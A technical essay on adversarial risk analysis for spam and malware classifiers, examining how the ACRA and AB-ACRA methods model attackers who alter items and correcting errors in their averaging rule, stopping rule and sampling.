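The argument for it in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* begins with a defender who knows which alteration the attacker made and can undo it. This defender should recover the original and classify that. A real defender doesn't know the alteration, but can form a probability for each possible original given what arrived, $p(X = x \mid X' = x')$, and average the classifier's answers accordingly:

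$$\arg\max_{d} \sum_{y} u(d, y) \sum_{x \in O(x')} p(y \mid X = x)\, p(X = x \mid X' = x')$$

In practice the defender draws likely originals, runs the classifier on each and averages the results. The classifier can be a random forest or a neural network, and the defender can use it without retraining it or having access to its internals. The defender still needs a model of how common each original is, $p(x)$.

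### An assumption about the label

The averaged rule is exact only under an additional assumption. By the laws of probability,

$$p(y \mid X' = x') = \sum_{x \in O(x')} p(y \mid X = x,\, X' = x')\, p(X = x \mid X' = x')$$

The averaged rule replaces the first factor with $p(y \mid X = x)$. This is correct if the observed instance provides no information about the label beyond what the original provides. The condition holds if the attacker alters all items in the same way, whatever their class, but fails if the attacker alters only malicious items, because the alteration then reveals the label. The defender at the start of the argument knows that the attacker altered the email, so they already know that it is spam and do not need a classifier.

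Both 2020 papers assume that the attacker alters only malicious items, and neither discusses this step. The abstract of the final version of AB-ACRA, which Gallego and colleagues published in 2024, still lists sampling originals given the observed instance as a key ingredient. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* models the attack as a channel $p(x' \mid x)$, the conditional distribution of the observed instance given the original. This channel may depend on the classifier's parameters but not on the label. Averaging is exact in that model, but the model excludes an attacker who leaves legitimate items unaltered, unless the original features determine the label with certainty.

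The two-word example shows the size of the error. With *q* = 0.2, an email that arrives with both words has a 30 percent chance of having started as (1,0) and a 70 percent chance of having started as (1,1). The classifier gives (1,0) a 90 percent probability of being spam and (1,1) a 31 percent probability. The averaged rule gives 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.31 = 0.49, so the filter delivers the email. But if the email started as (1,0) and arrived as (1,1), a spammer must have altered it, so it is certain to be spam. Replacing the 0.90 with 1 gives the exact answer of 0.52, so the filter should block the email.

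A difference of three percentage points matters only for borderline emails. It can be much larger for emails that arrive with the spam word alone:

| *q* | Both words, exact | Both words, averaged | Spam word only, exact | Spam word only, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.90 |

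An email that arrives as (1,0) has only one possible original, itself, so the averaged rule returns the unprotected classifier's answer of 0.90, whatever the defender believes about spammers. When all spammers add the good word, the filter blocks 30 legitimate emails without stopping any spam. ACRA delivered these emails because it took into account that a spammer would have disguised them, but the averaged rule ignores this evidence.

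A more confident classifier wouldn't necessarily avoid this. If it gave the unaltered form a 99 percent probability of being spam, but spammers left only one in a hundred such emails unaltered, the exact probability would be about 50 percent. The two 2020 papers may be close to this situation, or at least *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* may be, because it assumes that the attacker tries to modify every malicious item.

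### Keeping the simulated label

The error is easy to correct because the sampling procedure already produces the missing information. In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, the procedure draws an original from $p(x)$ and a label for it from $p(y \mid x)$. If the label is legitimate, it leaves the original unchanged, and if the label is malicious, it simulates the attack. If the result resembles the item that arrived, the procedure returns the original and discards the label.

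If the defender also keeps each draw's label, the share of malicious labels among the accepted draws estimates $p(+ \mid X' = x')$ directly. Suppose the procedure simulates 1,000 emails in the two-word example with *q* = 0.2. On average, 186 of them end up with both words: 56 spam emails with the word added, 40 spam emails that had it from the start, and 90 legitimate ones. Counting labels gives 96 out of 186, or 52 percent. The averaged rule instead applies the classifier to the same 186 originals. The classifier assigns a spam probability of 90 percent to the 56 and 31 percent to the other 130, so the average is 49 percent.

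Counting labels is noisier than averaging probabilities. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* used 20 sampled originals per email in its spam experiments. With 20 draws in the two-word example, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for counted labels and 6 for averaged probabilities. A defender with so few draws may do better with the averaged rule on emails where the two rules nearly agree. More draws reduce the noise but not the averaged rule's error.

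The correction also works without sampling if the possible originals are few enough to list. The defender computes

$$p(y \mid X' = x') \propto \sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \to x' \mid y)\, p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

and scales the results so that they add up to 1 over the classes. This is the ACRA rule again, since $p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$ equals $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Gallego's thesis describes the original method as suitable only for generative models, but a discriminative classifier combined with a separate model of $p(x)$ will do just as well, and the averaged rule requires that model anyway.

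## Modelling an attacker whose aims and beliefs are unknown

ACRA and AB-ACRA both depend on the attack probability, which a defender can't estimate from the training data because the data contain only unaltered items. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies adversarial risk analysis to threats from inside an organisation, allows a defender to take such probabilities from past experience or personal judgement, or to derive them from a model of the attacker's decision. ACRA uses such a model because a filter that checks for 54 words has far too many pairs of possible emails to judge one by one.

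### The attacker's choice

An attacker holding the malicious item *x* chooses from a list of alterations, one of which is to leave the item alone. Write $u_A(+,a)$ for the attacker's utility if the classifier flags the item after alteration *a*, and $u_A(-,a)$ for the utility if it lets the item through. Write $p_a$ for the attacker's probability that the classifier will flag it. An attacker who maximizes expected utility picks

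$$\arg\max_a \big[\, p_a\, u_A(+,a) + (1-p_a)\, u_A(-,a) \,\big]$$

The attacker may be unsure about $p_a$ itself. This does not affect the choice, because the expression is linear in $p_a$, so only the average of the attacker's possible values matters.

The defender knows neither the utilities nor the beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues therefore replace them with random quantities, $U_A$ and $P_a$, whose distributions express what the defender thinks they might be. The best alteration is then random too:

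$$A^*(x) = \arg\max_a \big[\, P_a\, U_A(+,a) + (1-P_a)\, U_A(-,a) \,\big]$$

The attack probability $p(x \to x' \mid +)$ is the probability that $A^*(x)$ turns *x* into *x′*. To estimate it, the defender draws *K* attackers, each with definite utilities and beliefs, works out what each would do with *x*, and counts:

$$\hat{p}(x \to x' \mid +) = \frac{\text{number of simulated attackers who turn } x \text{ into } x'}{K}$$

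Naveiro and colleagues used *K* = 1,000 attackers per original, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 percentage points. With a much smaller *K*, some unlikely but possible alterations would never come up and would get a probability of zero. For this case they suggest adding one to each alteration's count and dividing by *K* plus the number of alterations.

The simulations require a lot of computation. For an email with 13 possible originals, like the one in the previous section, the filter has to simulate 13,000 decisions. If it checks for 54 words, most of these decisions require comparing 44 alternatives.

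### Gains, losses and an appetite for risk

In ACRA, the attacker has a gain *Y* if the item gets through and a loss (a negative *Y*) if it doesn't, and pays a cost *B* for the alteration. The utility is

$$U_A = \exp\big(\rho\,(Y - B)\big)$$

Naveiro and colleagues draw the sizes of the gain and the loss from gamma distributions, which cover only positive numbers. A defender can specify these distributions with a best guess and a spread. In their spam experiments, both had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The cost per added word and *ρ* were each uniform between 0.4 and 0.6.

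A positive *ρ* means that the attacker likes risk. With *ρ* = 0.5, the attacker values an even chance of gaining or losing 5 units as much as a certain gain of 3.6, although the gamble's average is zero. Naveiro and colleagues assume that attackers like risk but offer no evidence that spammers do. *ρ* must also be the same for all the alternatives that one attacker compares, because changing it changes the scale of the utilities. The published pseudocode generates the utilities inside the loop over alterations, so implementations should keep *ρ* fixed throughout that loop.

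In its experiments, *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático* (Naveiro Flores, 2020) simulates a spammer with a gain of 5, a loss of 5, a cost of 0.5 per word and a *ρ* of 0.5.

| | Utility if delivered | Utility if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email left alone | 12.18 | 0.08 |
| One word added | 9.49 | 0.06 |

Suppose the attacker thinks that the filter will flag the unaltered email with probability 0.90. Sending it unaltered has an expected utility of 0.1 × 12.18 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 1.29. If adding a word lowers the probability of being flagged to *p*, the expected utility is 9.49 − 9.42*p*, which exceeds 1.29 when *p* is below about 0.87. The word only has to raise the chance of delivery from 10 to 13 percent, so these attackers rarely send such spam unaltered.

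With an exponential utility function, the cost of adding a word multiplies the utility of either outcome by 0.78, so the loss is small when the attacker's expected utility is already low. If an email has a 50% chance of being flagged, a word is worth adding only if it brings that chance below 36%. If the chance is already below 22%, no word is worth adding. A risk-neutral attacker with the same gains and costs would add a word whenever it lowered the chance by more than five percentage points.

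When the cost and *ρ* vary across their ranges, the break-even point stays near 0.87, between about 0.86 and 0.88. The simulated attackers in the spam experiments therefore have nearly the same aims and differ almost entirely in their beliefs about the filter.

Later versions simplify the utilities. *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019), which introduced the malware adaptation AROA, gives the attacker a utility of 1 if the malware gets past the detector and 0 if it is stopped. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* does the same for spam and treats the cost of altering an email as negligible. The attacker then picks the version with the lowest $P_a$. The defender no longer has to guess the attacker's gains, costs and appetite for risk, but the modelled attacker never decides that an alteration isn't worth making.

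When there are several types of malware, Gallego and colleagues draw the attacker's utilities from beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1. A defender who knows only how the attacker ranks the outcomes can discard the draws that violate the ranking. In their model, the attacker gains nothing if the detector mistakes a trojan for adware, because the detector still flags the file. This assumption may be too simple, since the right countermeasure depends on the type of malware, as they also point out.

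### The attacker's belief about the filter

The attacker's belief $P_a$ is harder to model than the utilities, because it is about the defender. Naveiro and colleagues use a shortcut. They take the defender's own probability that the altered email is spam, call it *r*, and draw the attacker's belief from a beta distribution with mean *r*. To compute *r* for an email *x′*, they count every spam email that could have become *x′*, as well as the spam that started in that form:

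$$r = \frac{p(+)\sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \mid +)}{p(+)\sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \mid +) + p(-)\,p(X = x' \mid -)}$$

In the two-word filter of the previous section, where a spammer can only add the good word, *r* is 0.90 for an email with the spam word alone and 0.78 for one with both words. An attacker with exactly these beliefs and the utilities in the table above would always add the good word.

The defender also has to choose a variance *v*, which expresses how uncertain the attacker's belief is. The two parameters of the beta distribution are then

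$$\delta_1 = r\,s, \qquad \delta_2 = (1-r)\,s, \qquad \text{where } s = \frac{r(1-r)}{v} - 1$$

Naveiro and colleagues limit the variance to

$$\Delta = \min\left\{\frac{r^2(1-r)}{1+r},\ \frac{r(1-r)^2}{2-r}\right\}$$

and set *v* to a fraction *k* of this bound. The bound keeps both parameters at 1 or more, so the distribution can't have peaks at both 0 and 1. If *r* is 0.5, the widest distribution it allows is uniform. If *r* is 0.90, the standard deviation can be at most 9 percentage points.

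The choice of *k* can change decisions, and nothing in the training data indicates the right value. In the two-word filter, a spammer whose email contains only the spam word adds the good word almost every time if *k* is 0.01, about 92 percent of the time if *k* is 0.1, and about 66 percent of the time if *k* is at the bound. Under the 0/1 utility, ACRA blocks emails with both words in all three cases. But it delivers emails with only the spam word once the probability of this attack exceeds 0.89, so it delivers them if *k* is 0.01 or 0.1 and blocks them if *k* is at the bound.

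### Taking the attacker's beliefs from the defender's classifier

The attacker has never seen the defender's classifier, so there may be little reason for the attacker's beliefs to centre on its output. Assuming that they do is arguably cautious. Spammers can test a filter by sending it emails, as Lowd and Meek showed, and they can train a similar filter on public data. The variance allows for some ignorance, but it only spreads the beliefs around *r*, so it doesn't cover an attacker who is systematically wrong, such as one targeting an older version of the filter.

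The attacker also needs the probability that the filter will flag the email, whereas *r* is the probability that the email is spam. Under the 0/1 utility, a filter flags every email it gives more than a 50 percent probability of being spam. A filter that gave the two forms probabilities of 0.90 and 0.78 would block both, and an attacker who knew this wouldn't bother to add the word. A perfectly informed attacker's probability that a fixed filter will flag an email is always 0 or 1. If the defender can't tell which it is, the distribution for $P_a$ should have peaks at 0 and 1. Naveiro and colleagues rule out this shape because they think it makes no sense here. Their attacker can tell that one email looks more suspicious than another but doesn't know the filter's threshold.

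The formula for *r* also counts some spam twice. In the two-word example, all the spam that started with the spam word alone counts towards both the value of 0.78, as if every spammer had added the good word, and the value of 0.90 for the unaltered form, as if none had.

The simulation draws the attacker's belief about each version separately, which causes a less obvious problem. If an email has an *r* of 0.90, a *k* of 0.1 and the utilities above, and the only available change is to add one word that has no effect on *r*, about a quarter of the simulated attackers will add it because they happen to draw a lower probability for the altered version. With 42 such words to choose from, more than four in five will add one. Real attackers' errors are probably correlated, since someone who overestimates a filter is likely to overestimate it for similar emails. Separate draws therefore exaggerate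 how often attackers alter their emails when they have many options.

AB-ACRA also bases the attacker's beliefs on the defender's classifier. Gallego and colleagues average the classifier's outputs over items close to the altered version and use the result as the mean of the beta distribution. The averaging blurs the classifier's exact output, but the attacker's errors still centre on it.

### Where the regress stops

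The shortcut replaces a longer chain of reasoning. The filter's behaviour depends on the defender's forecast of the attacker, so an attacker who wants to predict the filter has to guess that forecast. To model this guess, the defender has to consider what the attacker thinks the defender expects the attacker to do, and so on indefinitely. Game theorists stop the chain by assuming common knowledge or a shared prior.

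Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, wrote the chain out level by level. At each level, the defender assigns distributions to one side's utilities and probabilities and works out that side's best choice, which is then used at the level below. The defender stops at the level where there is no further information and assigns a distribution directly to the choice there. If the defender knows nothing about that choice, the distribution can be noninformative, such as a uniform one. Rios and Rios Insua add that if the final recommendation is sensitive to this last distribution, the defender needs more information before acting on it.

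Their example is a decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The defender sees an 80 percent chance that the hijackers belong to a class that can analyse the defender's problem, and a 20 percent chance that they belong to a class whose reasoning the defender knows little about. For the first class, the chain goes one level further and ends in a uniform distribution for what the hijackers think the defender expects of them. For the second class, the defender directly assigns the hijackers a belief that marshals are about 75 percent likely. The simulation gives a probability of an attempted hijacking of 0.84 for the first class and 0.39 for the second, or 0.75 overall. The defender's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

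In the example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above 0.31. The recommendation would change only if the figure for the first class fell from 0.84 to below 0.30, so replacing the uniform distribution at the end of the chain with another is unlikely to matter much.

In ACRA the chain stops at the first level, with *r*. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the next level would require distributions for the attacker's view of everything in the defender's decision rule, including the attack probabilities. Like Rios and Rios Insua, they recommend stopping when the defender lacks the information to go further. For spam filters this happens early, since few defenders know what spammers think about the filter's forecasts. Stopping early may also be realistic. Rios Insua and colleagues (2020) connect these nested models to level-k thinking, a theory in which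 people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. But a short chain is only as reliable as the assumptions at its last level, and the two-word example suggests that a filter's decisions can be more sensitive to those assumptions than the decision about marshals is.

### Attackers who do not maximize expected utility

The simulation assumes that each attacker finds the best alteration on the list. Rios and Rios Insua defend this assumption for terrorists by citing research that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they are likely to cause significant damage. They add that an analyst could replace expected utility with another optimization rule without changing the method. Spammers and malware authors usually want money, which makes the assumption plausible for them too. But *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* describes the assumption as known to be inaccurate in some situations,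 and the phishing attackers who cropped and blurred their images weren't using the optimization methods in the research literature.

One alternative is to make the probability of each action proportional to its expected utility, as Paté-Cornell and Guikema proposed for terrorism. In the two-word example, this gives a probability of 0.63 that a spammer with the central utilities and beliefs adds the good word. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximizes expected utility would certainly choose the best action. The probabilities also depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every utility changes the probabilities without changing which action is best.

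A more flexible approach is to model uncertainty about how the attacker makes decisions. In adversarial risk analysis this is called concept uncertainty, which is distinct from uncertainty about what the attacker wants or believes. Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos (2016), in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, consider opponents who act at random, look for a Nash equilibrium or use level-k thinking, among others. The defender forecasts what each kind of opponent would do, then averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of facing that kind.

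Suppose the defender of the two-word filter gives 60 percent weight to a maximizer who adds the good word with probability 0.92, 20 percent to a spammer who decides by tossing a coin, and 20 percent to one who never alters anything. The attack probability is then 0.65. The filter still blocks emails with both words, and it now also blocks those with the spam word alone, which it would deliver if the defender assumed that all spammers were maximizers. Giving even modest weight to spammers who often leave their emails unaltered stops the filter from treating the spam word alone as evidence that an email is legitimate.

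Researchers have worked out some of these alternatives in other settings, such as sealed-bid auctions (*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Auctions Using Mirror Equilibrium and Bayes Nash Equilibrium*). The ACRA and AB-ACRA papers of 2018 to 2020 simulate only attackers who maximize expected utility.

### Alterations missing from the list

The simulation covers only the alterations on the defender's list, however many attackers the defender samples. In their main spam experiments, Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker add at most one word. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* allowed up to two changes, which could include removing words typical of spam.

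Protection based on an incomplete list of possible attacks can cause more mistakes than no protection. Suppose the defender of the two-word filter is sure that every spammer whose email contains the spam word but not the good word will add the good word, but the spammers misspell the spam word instead. For every 1,000 emails, the filter delivers the 280 misspelled ones. It also blocks 90 legitimate emails with both words while stopping only 40 spam emails. The unprotected filter would also deliver the misspelled emails, but it would make 20 fewer mistakes in total.

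Rios Insua and colleagues (2020) call the choice of possible alterations a core element of any defence, and warn that convenient choices may not represent real attacks. Their example is image recognition, where researchers often limit the attacker to tiny changes in the pixels, although a printed sticker could also fool a classifier. The defender can add alterations to the model, but this slows the simulation and requires a plausible penalty to the simulated attacker for each one. For instance, if the penalty for removing a word typical of spam is no greater than for adding a harmless one, the forecast will leave out the damage to the sales pitch.

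### Where the distributions come from

Harsanyi's objection to Kadane and Larkey is a practical problem here, since someone has to supply all these distributions. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) states that the defender has to assume a functional form for the attacker's utility and a distribution for its parameters. An expert on spam may have a view on how often spammers add words, but probably not on their coefficient of risk proneness.

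Rios and Rios Insua reply that breaking the problem down makes it easier, because different experts can contribute what they know. Someone who has studied the spam trade can estimate a spammer's income per delivered email, and an engineer can estimate the effort of rewriting a message. This is a good argument for the attacker's gains and effort, but it is less convincing for the attacker's beliefs, which account for most of the variation in the simulations and for which Naveiro and colleagues resort to using the classifier itself.

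The defender can at least check whether the uncertain inputs affect the classifier's decisions. In the two-word filter, the choice of *k* changes the decision about emails with the spam word alone but not about emails with both words, so it is worth collecting data on *k*.

### Several attackers

A mixture over types of attacker can describe either one attacker of unknown type or a population of different attackers. The calculation is the same for a single email but differs over many. If one spammer sends all the emails, each email is evidence about that spammer's type and therefore about the next email. If the emails come from thousands of independent spammers, the defender mainly learns how common each type is.

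Attackers may also influence one another, for example by sharing tools or by overusing the same good words. In 2012, Rios and Rios Insua left problems with several attackers, including cooperation between them, to later work. Naveiro and colleagues mentioned several attackers as a possible extension in 2019, and Rios Insua and colleagues still listed them as future research in 2020. The marshals example includes two classes of attacker, but only one is present.

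### Learning from repeated encounters

The original ACRA treats each email as if it were the first. Naveiro and colleagues proposed learning the attacker's utilities and probabilities from repeated encounters, but did not implement the idea.

A version exists for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Rios Insua and colleagues (2020) describe a program that keeps several models of its opponent, which differ in how many steps ahead the opponent reasons, and a count for each model. Whenever the opponent acts, the program increases the count of the model that accounts for the action, which gives that model more weight in later forecasts. They also use repeated rounds of the game Chicken to illustrate the value of modelling an opponent. If one player is aggressive and the other gives way, the aggressive player gains 1 and the other loses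 2. If both are aggressive, each loses 4. A learner that tracked how often its opponent had chosen each action reached the outcome that was best for it, whereas learning went badly when neither player modelled the other.

Applying this to a filter isn't straightforward, because each player in Chicken sees what the other did, while a filter receives only the email that arrives. Even a user who reports the email as spam can't say what it looked like before the spammer altered it.

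The defender can still learn something about the attacker from the overall mix of emails. In the two-word example, the share of emails with both words rises from 13 to 41 percent as the attack probability goes from 0 to 1. If the defender finds both words in 27 percent of 1,000 emails, the attack probability is about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05. This estimate needs no assumptions about the spammers' utilities or beliefs, but it does assume that the original emails haven't changed since training and that only one kind of alteration needs estimating. With 54 words and several alterations at once, many combinations of attack probabilities could produce the same traffic, so the defender would still need a model of the attacker to choose between them.

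## Sampling originals that cannot be listed

A model of the attacker is only useful to a spam filter if the filter can run it on every email that arrives. In ACRA this takes a lot of computing. Naveiro and colleagues give the cost of classifying one item as

$$K \times |O(x')| \times G$$

Here *K* is the number of simulated attackers per possible original, $|O(x')|$ is the number of possible originals, and *G* is the computation needed to work out one attacker's choice.

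Suppose an email arrives with 10 of the 54 words that the filter checks for. If the spammer can add at most one word, the email has 11 possible originals. If the spammer can add up to two, there are 45 more. With no limit, any subset of the ten words could have been the original, so there are 1,024 possibilities. The table shows the effect with *K* = 1,000. The last column gives the total number of alternatives that the simulated attackers have to compare.

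| Words the spammer can add | Possible originals | Simulated attackers | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 11 | 11,000 | 505,000 |
| At most 2 | 56 | 56,000 | 60 million |
| Any number | 1,024 | 1,024,000 | about $10^{21}$ |

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to assume that the attacker can do less. Naveiro and colleagues suggest ruling out changes to some words, capping the number of added words, or penalizing each added word. But the forecast then leaves out any attacker who does something else, so they also looked for ways to reduce the computation without restricting the attacker.

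### Drawing from the possible originals

ACRA flags an item if the sum of $p(x \to x' \mid +)\,p(x \mid +)$ over the possible originals exceeds the threshold *t*. The defender can estimate this sum from a sample. But if the defender drew malicious items at random and kept only those that could have become *x′*, nearly every draw would be wasted. If the possible originals make up one in a million spam emails, only about one draw in a million would be useful.

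Naveiro and colleagues instead draw only from the possible originals, picking each in proportion to $p(x \mid +)$. This is a form of importance sampling, which means drawing from a more convenient distribution and correcting for the difference. The correction here is a single number, the total probability of the possible originals:

$$Q = \sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \mid +)$$

With *N* draws $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the estimate is *Q* times the average attack probability in the sample:

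$$\sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \to x' \mid +)\, p(x \mid +) \;\approx\; \frac{Q}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n \to x' \mid +)$$

In the two-word filter, an email with both words has two possible originals, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 in spam, so *Q* is 0.8. On average, seven in eight draws are (1,0), the email with only the spam word. If half of the spammers who start with that email add the good word, the average attack probability is 7/8 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.5625. Multiplying this by *Q* gives 0.45, the same as the exact sum.

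The number of simulated attackers falls from *K* times the number of possible originals to *K* times *N*. The defender still has to calculate *Q* over every possible original, but this involves no simulated attackers. For 56 originals, it means adding 56 numbers that the classifier already supplies.

With naive Bayes, even a very long list is no obstacle if the spammer can add any number of words. Each word in the email was either there from the start or not, and the probabilities of these two cases add up to 1. *Q* is then just the probability that a spam email lacks all the words missing from *x′*:

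$$Q = \prod_{i:\,x'_i = 0} p(x_i = 0 \mid +)$$

The defender draws an original by keeping each word in the email with probability $p(x_i = 1 \mid +)$. This avoids listing all 1,024 originals, but each simulated attacker must still compare trillions of alternatives.

*Q* is also an upper bound on the sum, because no attack probability can exceed 1. If *Q* is below *t*, the filter can deliver the email without simulating any attacker. This is the case for the two-word filter when blocking a legitimate email has a utility of −10.

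### When to stop drawing

Some emails are so clearly over the threshold that a few draws are enough. Naveiro and colleagues therefore check the estimate after each draw. Write $\tilde I_m$ for the estimate after *m* draws and $\tilde\Delta_m$ for its uncertainty. The filter flags the email and stops as soon as

$$\tilde I_m - 2\tilde\Delta_m > t$$

If this hasn't happened when the budget of *N* draws runs out, the filter delivers the email.

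Two of the published formulas for this rule need correcting. The running update of the estimate leaves out *Q*. It should be

$$\tilde I_m = \frac{(m-1)\,\tilde I_{m-1} + Q\,p(x_m \to x' \mid +)}{m}$$

The formula for $\tilde\Delta$ gives the spread of the individual terms, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The uncertainty of an average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. In the example above, the terms have a standard deviation of 0.13, so a large sample gives 0.45 − 0.26 = 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.225 even though the sum itself is twice the threshold. With the correct standard error, 16 typical draws would give 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.38, and the filter would flag the email.

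Checking after every draw is also risky at the start, when the spread can be zero by chance. Suppose only one in ten spammers holding (1,0) adds the good word. The true sum is 0.17, so the filter should deliver the email. But one time in 64, the first two draws are both the email with both words. The estimate is then 0.8 with no apparent uncertainty, and the filter flags the email. Requiring a minimum number of draws before the first check would mostly prevent this.

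The rule stops early only to flag an email, so every delivered email uses the full budget. It also delivers any email whose estimate is still uncertain. Small samples should therefore make the filter miss more spam rather than block more legitimate mail, as happened in the spam tests of Naveiro and colleagues. If the defender also stopped once $\tilde I_m + 2\tilde\Delta_m$ fell below *t*, clearly legitimate emails would take less time too.

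### Fewer simulated attackers

Another option is to use a smaller *K*. The smoothing described earlier adds one to each alteration's count so that unlikely alterations don't get a probability of zero. This is equivalent to starting from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which all sets of probabilities are equally plausible. But when there are many possible alterations, the added counts outweigh the simulated ones.

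Suppose an original has 9 of the 54 words, *K* = 100, and all 100 simulated attackers choose the same alteration. If they can add one word, they have 46 alternatives, and the smoothed attack probability is 101/146, or 0.69. If they can add two, they have 1,036 alternatives, and the probability drops to 101/1,136, or 0.09, so the filter would badly underestimate the attack. Adding much less than one to each count would avoid this.

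Naveiro and colleagues also suggest carefully estimating the attack probability for a limited number of pairs of originals and observed instances, then fitting a regression to predict it for all other pairs. Most of the computation would then happen before the emails arrive. They do not report testing this. The defender would have to refit the regression whenever the filter changed, because the simulated attackers' beliefs come from the filter.

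The simulations are independent, so the defender can spread them over many processors. To apply the stopping rule, one computer must collect the results and check periodically whether the others can stop. Parallel computing shortens the wait, but the total computation stays the same or increases slightly.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

All these shortcuts still involve an attack probability for each original drawn. AB-ACRA avoids calculating these probabilities by using approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a method from population genetics for cases where it is easy to simulate what a cause would produce but hard to calculate the probability of a given result.

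*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with a thrown ball. The force of the throw is fixed, but the angle is unknown, and both the wind and the measurement vary. The ball lands 13 metres away, and the task is to infer the angle. With approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), one draws many plausible angles, simulates a throw for each, and keeps the angles whose throws land close to 13 metres. The kept angles fall into a low group and a high group, since a ball thrown at a medium angle would go further. This method doesn't require a formula for the probability of landing at 13 metres.

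In the filter, the original email corresponds to the angle, and the email that arrives corresponds to the distance. Simulated spammers take the place of the wind. Naveiro Flores sets out the procedure for an observed instance *x′*:

1. Draw an item *x* from a model of clean data, $p(x)$.
2. Draw a label for it from the classifier's probabilities, $p(y \mid x)$.
3. If the label is legitimate, leave the item unchanged. If it is malicious, draw the utilities and beliefs of one attacker and alter the item in the way that this attacker would prefer. Call the result $\tilde x'$.
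4. If $\tilde x'$ matches *x′*, keep *x*. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

The defender repeats this until there are enough originals for the averaged rule. They do not use the label from step 2 again, which causes the error discussed earlier.

Nobody has to list the possible originals, because an item that could not have become *x′* will never match it. Each draw also needs only one attacker rather than *K*, because an alteration that 30 percent of attackers would choose comes up in 30 percent of the draws of that original.

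The model of clean data only has to generate items. Naveiro Flores suggests a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic examples without assigning them probabilities. The defender could also draw items from the training data.

Sampling originals without simulating attackers takes less computation. Naveiro Flores describes treating all items within a certain distance of *x′* as equally likely, or making each item's probability inversely proportional to its distance from *x′*. The inverse-distance version has to exclude *x′* itself, whose distance is zero, so it assumes that every item arrives altered. Both versions ignore how common each original is. In the malware tests, the equal-probability version did no better than no protection.

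### Why exact matching works

Suppose for now that the features are discrete and that step 4 requires a perfect match. The procedure draws a given original *x* with probability $p(x)$. It then keeps *x* if the simulated result equals *x′*, which has probability

$$p(X' = x' \mid X = x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, p(x \to x' \mid y)$$

The probability of drawing *x* and keeping it is therefore $p(x)\,p(X' = x' \mid X = x)$. To get the share of *x* among all the kept originals, divide by the total for every original:

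$$\frac{p(x)\, p(X' = x' \mid X = x)}{\sum_{z} p(z)\, p(X' = x' \mid X = z)} = p(X = x \mid X' = x')$$

This is Bayes' rule, so the kept originals follow exactly the distribution that the defender wants.

The denominator, $p(X' = x')$, is the probability that a randomly chosen item arrives as *x′*, and it is also the share of draws that the procedure keeps. In the two-word filter with one in five spammers adding the good word, 186 of every 1,000 emails arrive with both words, so the defender needs about 5.4 draws for each original kept. A filter with more features divides the same emails among many more forms, so each form becomes rare.

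### Tolerance and summary statistics

The malware detector uses 76 yes-or-no features, which allow about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ different files. Suppose each feature of a simulated file agrees with the file that arrived 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. About one in 23 million simulated files would match perfectly. To get 20 originals, the detector would have to simulate about 460 million files.

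The standard solution is to accept near matches. The defender chooses a distance, such as the number of features that differ, and a tolerance, the largest distance at which a draw still counts as a match. According to the article on *abctools*, a software package for ABC, this gives a poor approximation unless the data have few dimensions, because close matches also become rare when there are more values to match. The defender can therefore compare a few summary statistics instead, which are quantities meant to capture what matters about an item.

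For malware, Naveiro Flores used 12 of the 76 features as the summary, namely those with the largest coefficients in the classifier. Under the same 80 percent assumption, these are the shares of draws that the procedure would keep:

| Features compared | Perfect match | Up to 1 difference | Up to 2 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 117,000 |
| The 12 in the summary | 7% | 27% | 56% |

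The summary makes the method feasible, and a looser tolerance speeds it up further. As described in the text, AB-ACRA accepts only distances below the tolerance, but its pseudocode also accepts distances equal to it. If the distance counts differing features, a tolerance of 1 requires a perfect match on the 12 features according to the text, but allows up to one difference according to the pseudocode.

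Both shortcuts distort the result. If the tolerance is so loose that every draw passes, the kept originals are just a random sample of clean items, and every file gets the same answer. Naveiro Flores tried tolerances from 1 to 7, and accuracy fell as the tolerance rose.

A badly chosen summary can do as much damage. Suppose the two-word filter compares only the spam word. The procedure then keeps every draw with the spam word, with or without the good word, and 73 percent of these are spam. The filter therefore estimates a 73 percent probability of spam whether or not the email also has the good word. If one in five spammers adds the good word, the correct probabilities are 52 percent for an email with both words and 88 percent for one with only the spam word. If blocking a legitimate email has a utility of −2, the filter should block only above 60 percent, so it blocks emails with both words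 when it should deliver them. Simulating the attacker also has no effect on the estimate, which stays at 73 percent however many spammers add the good word, because adding it doesn't change whether a draw matches.

The features that matter most to the classifier are a sensible choice because an attacker has the most to gain from changing them. But then the other 64 features of the received file don't affect which originals the procedure keeps. The classifier runs on the kept originals, whose other 64 features may come from quite different programs, so most of what those features revealed about the received file is lost.

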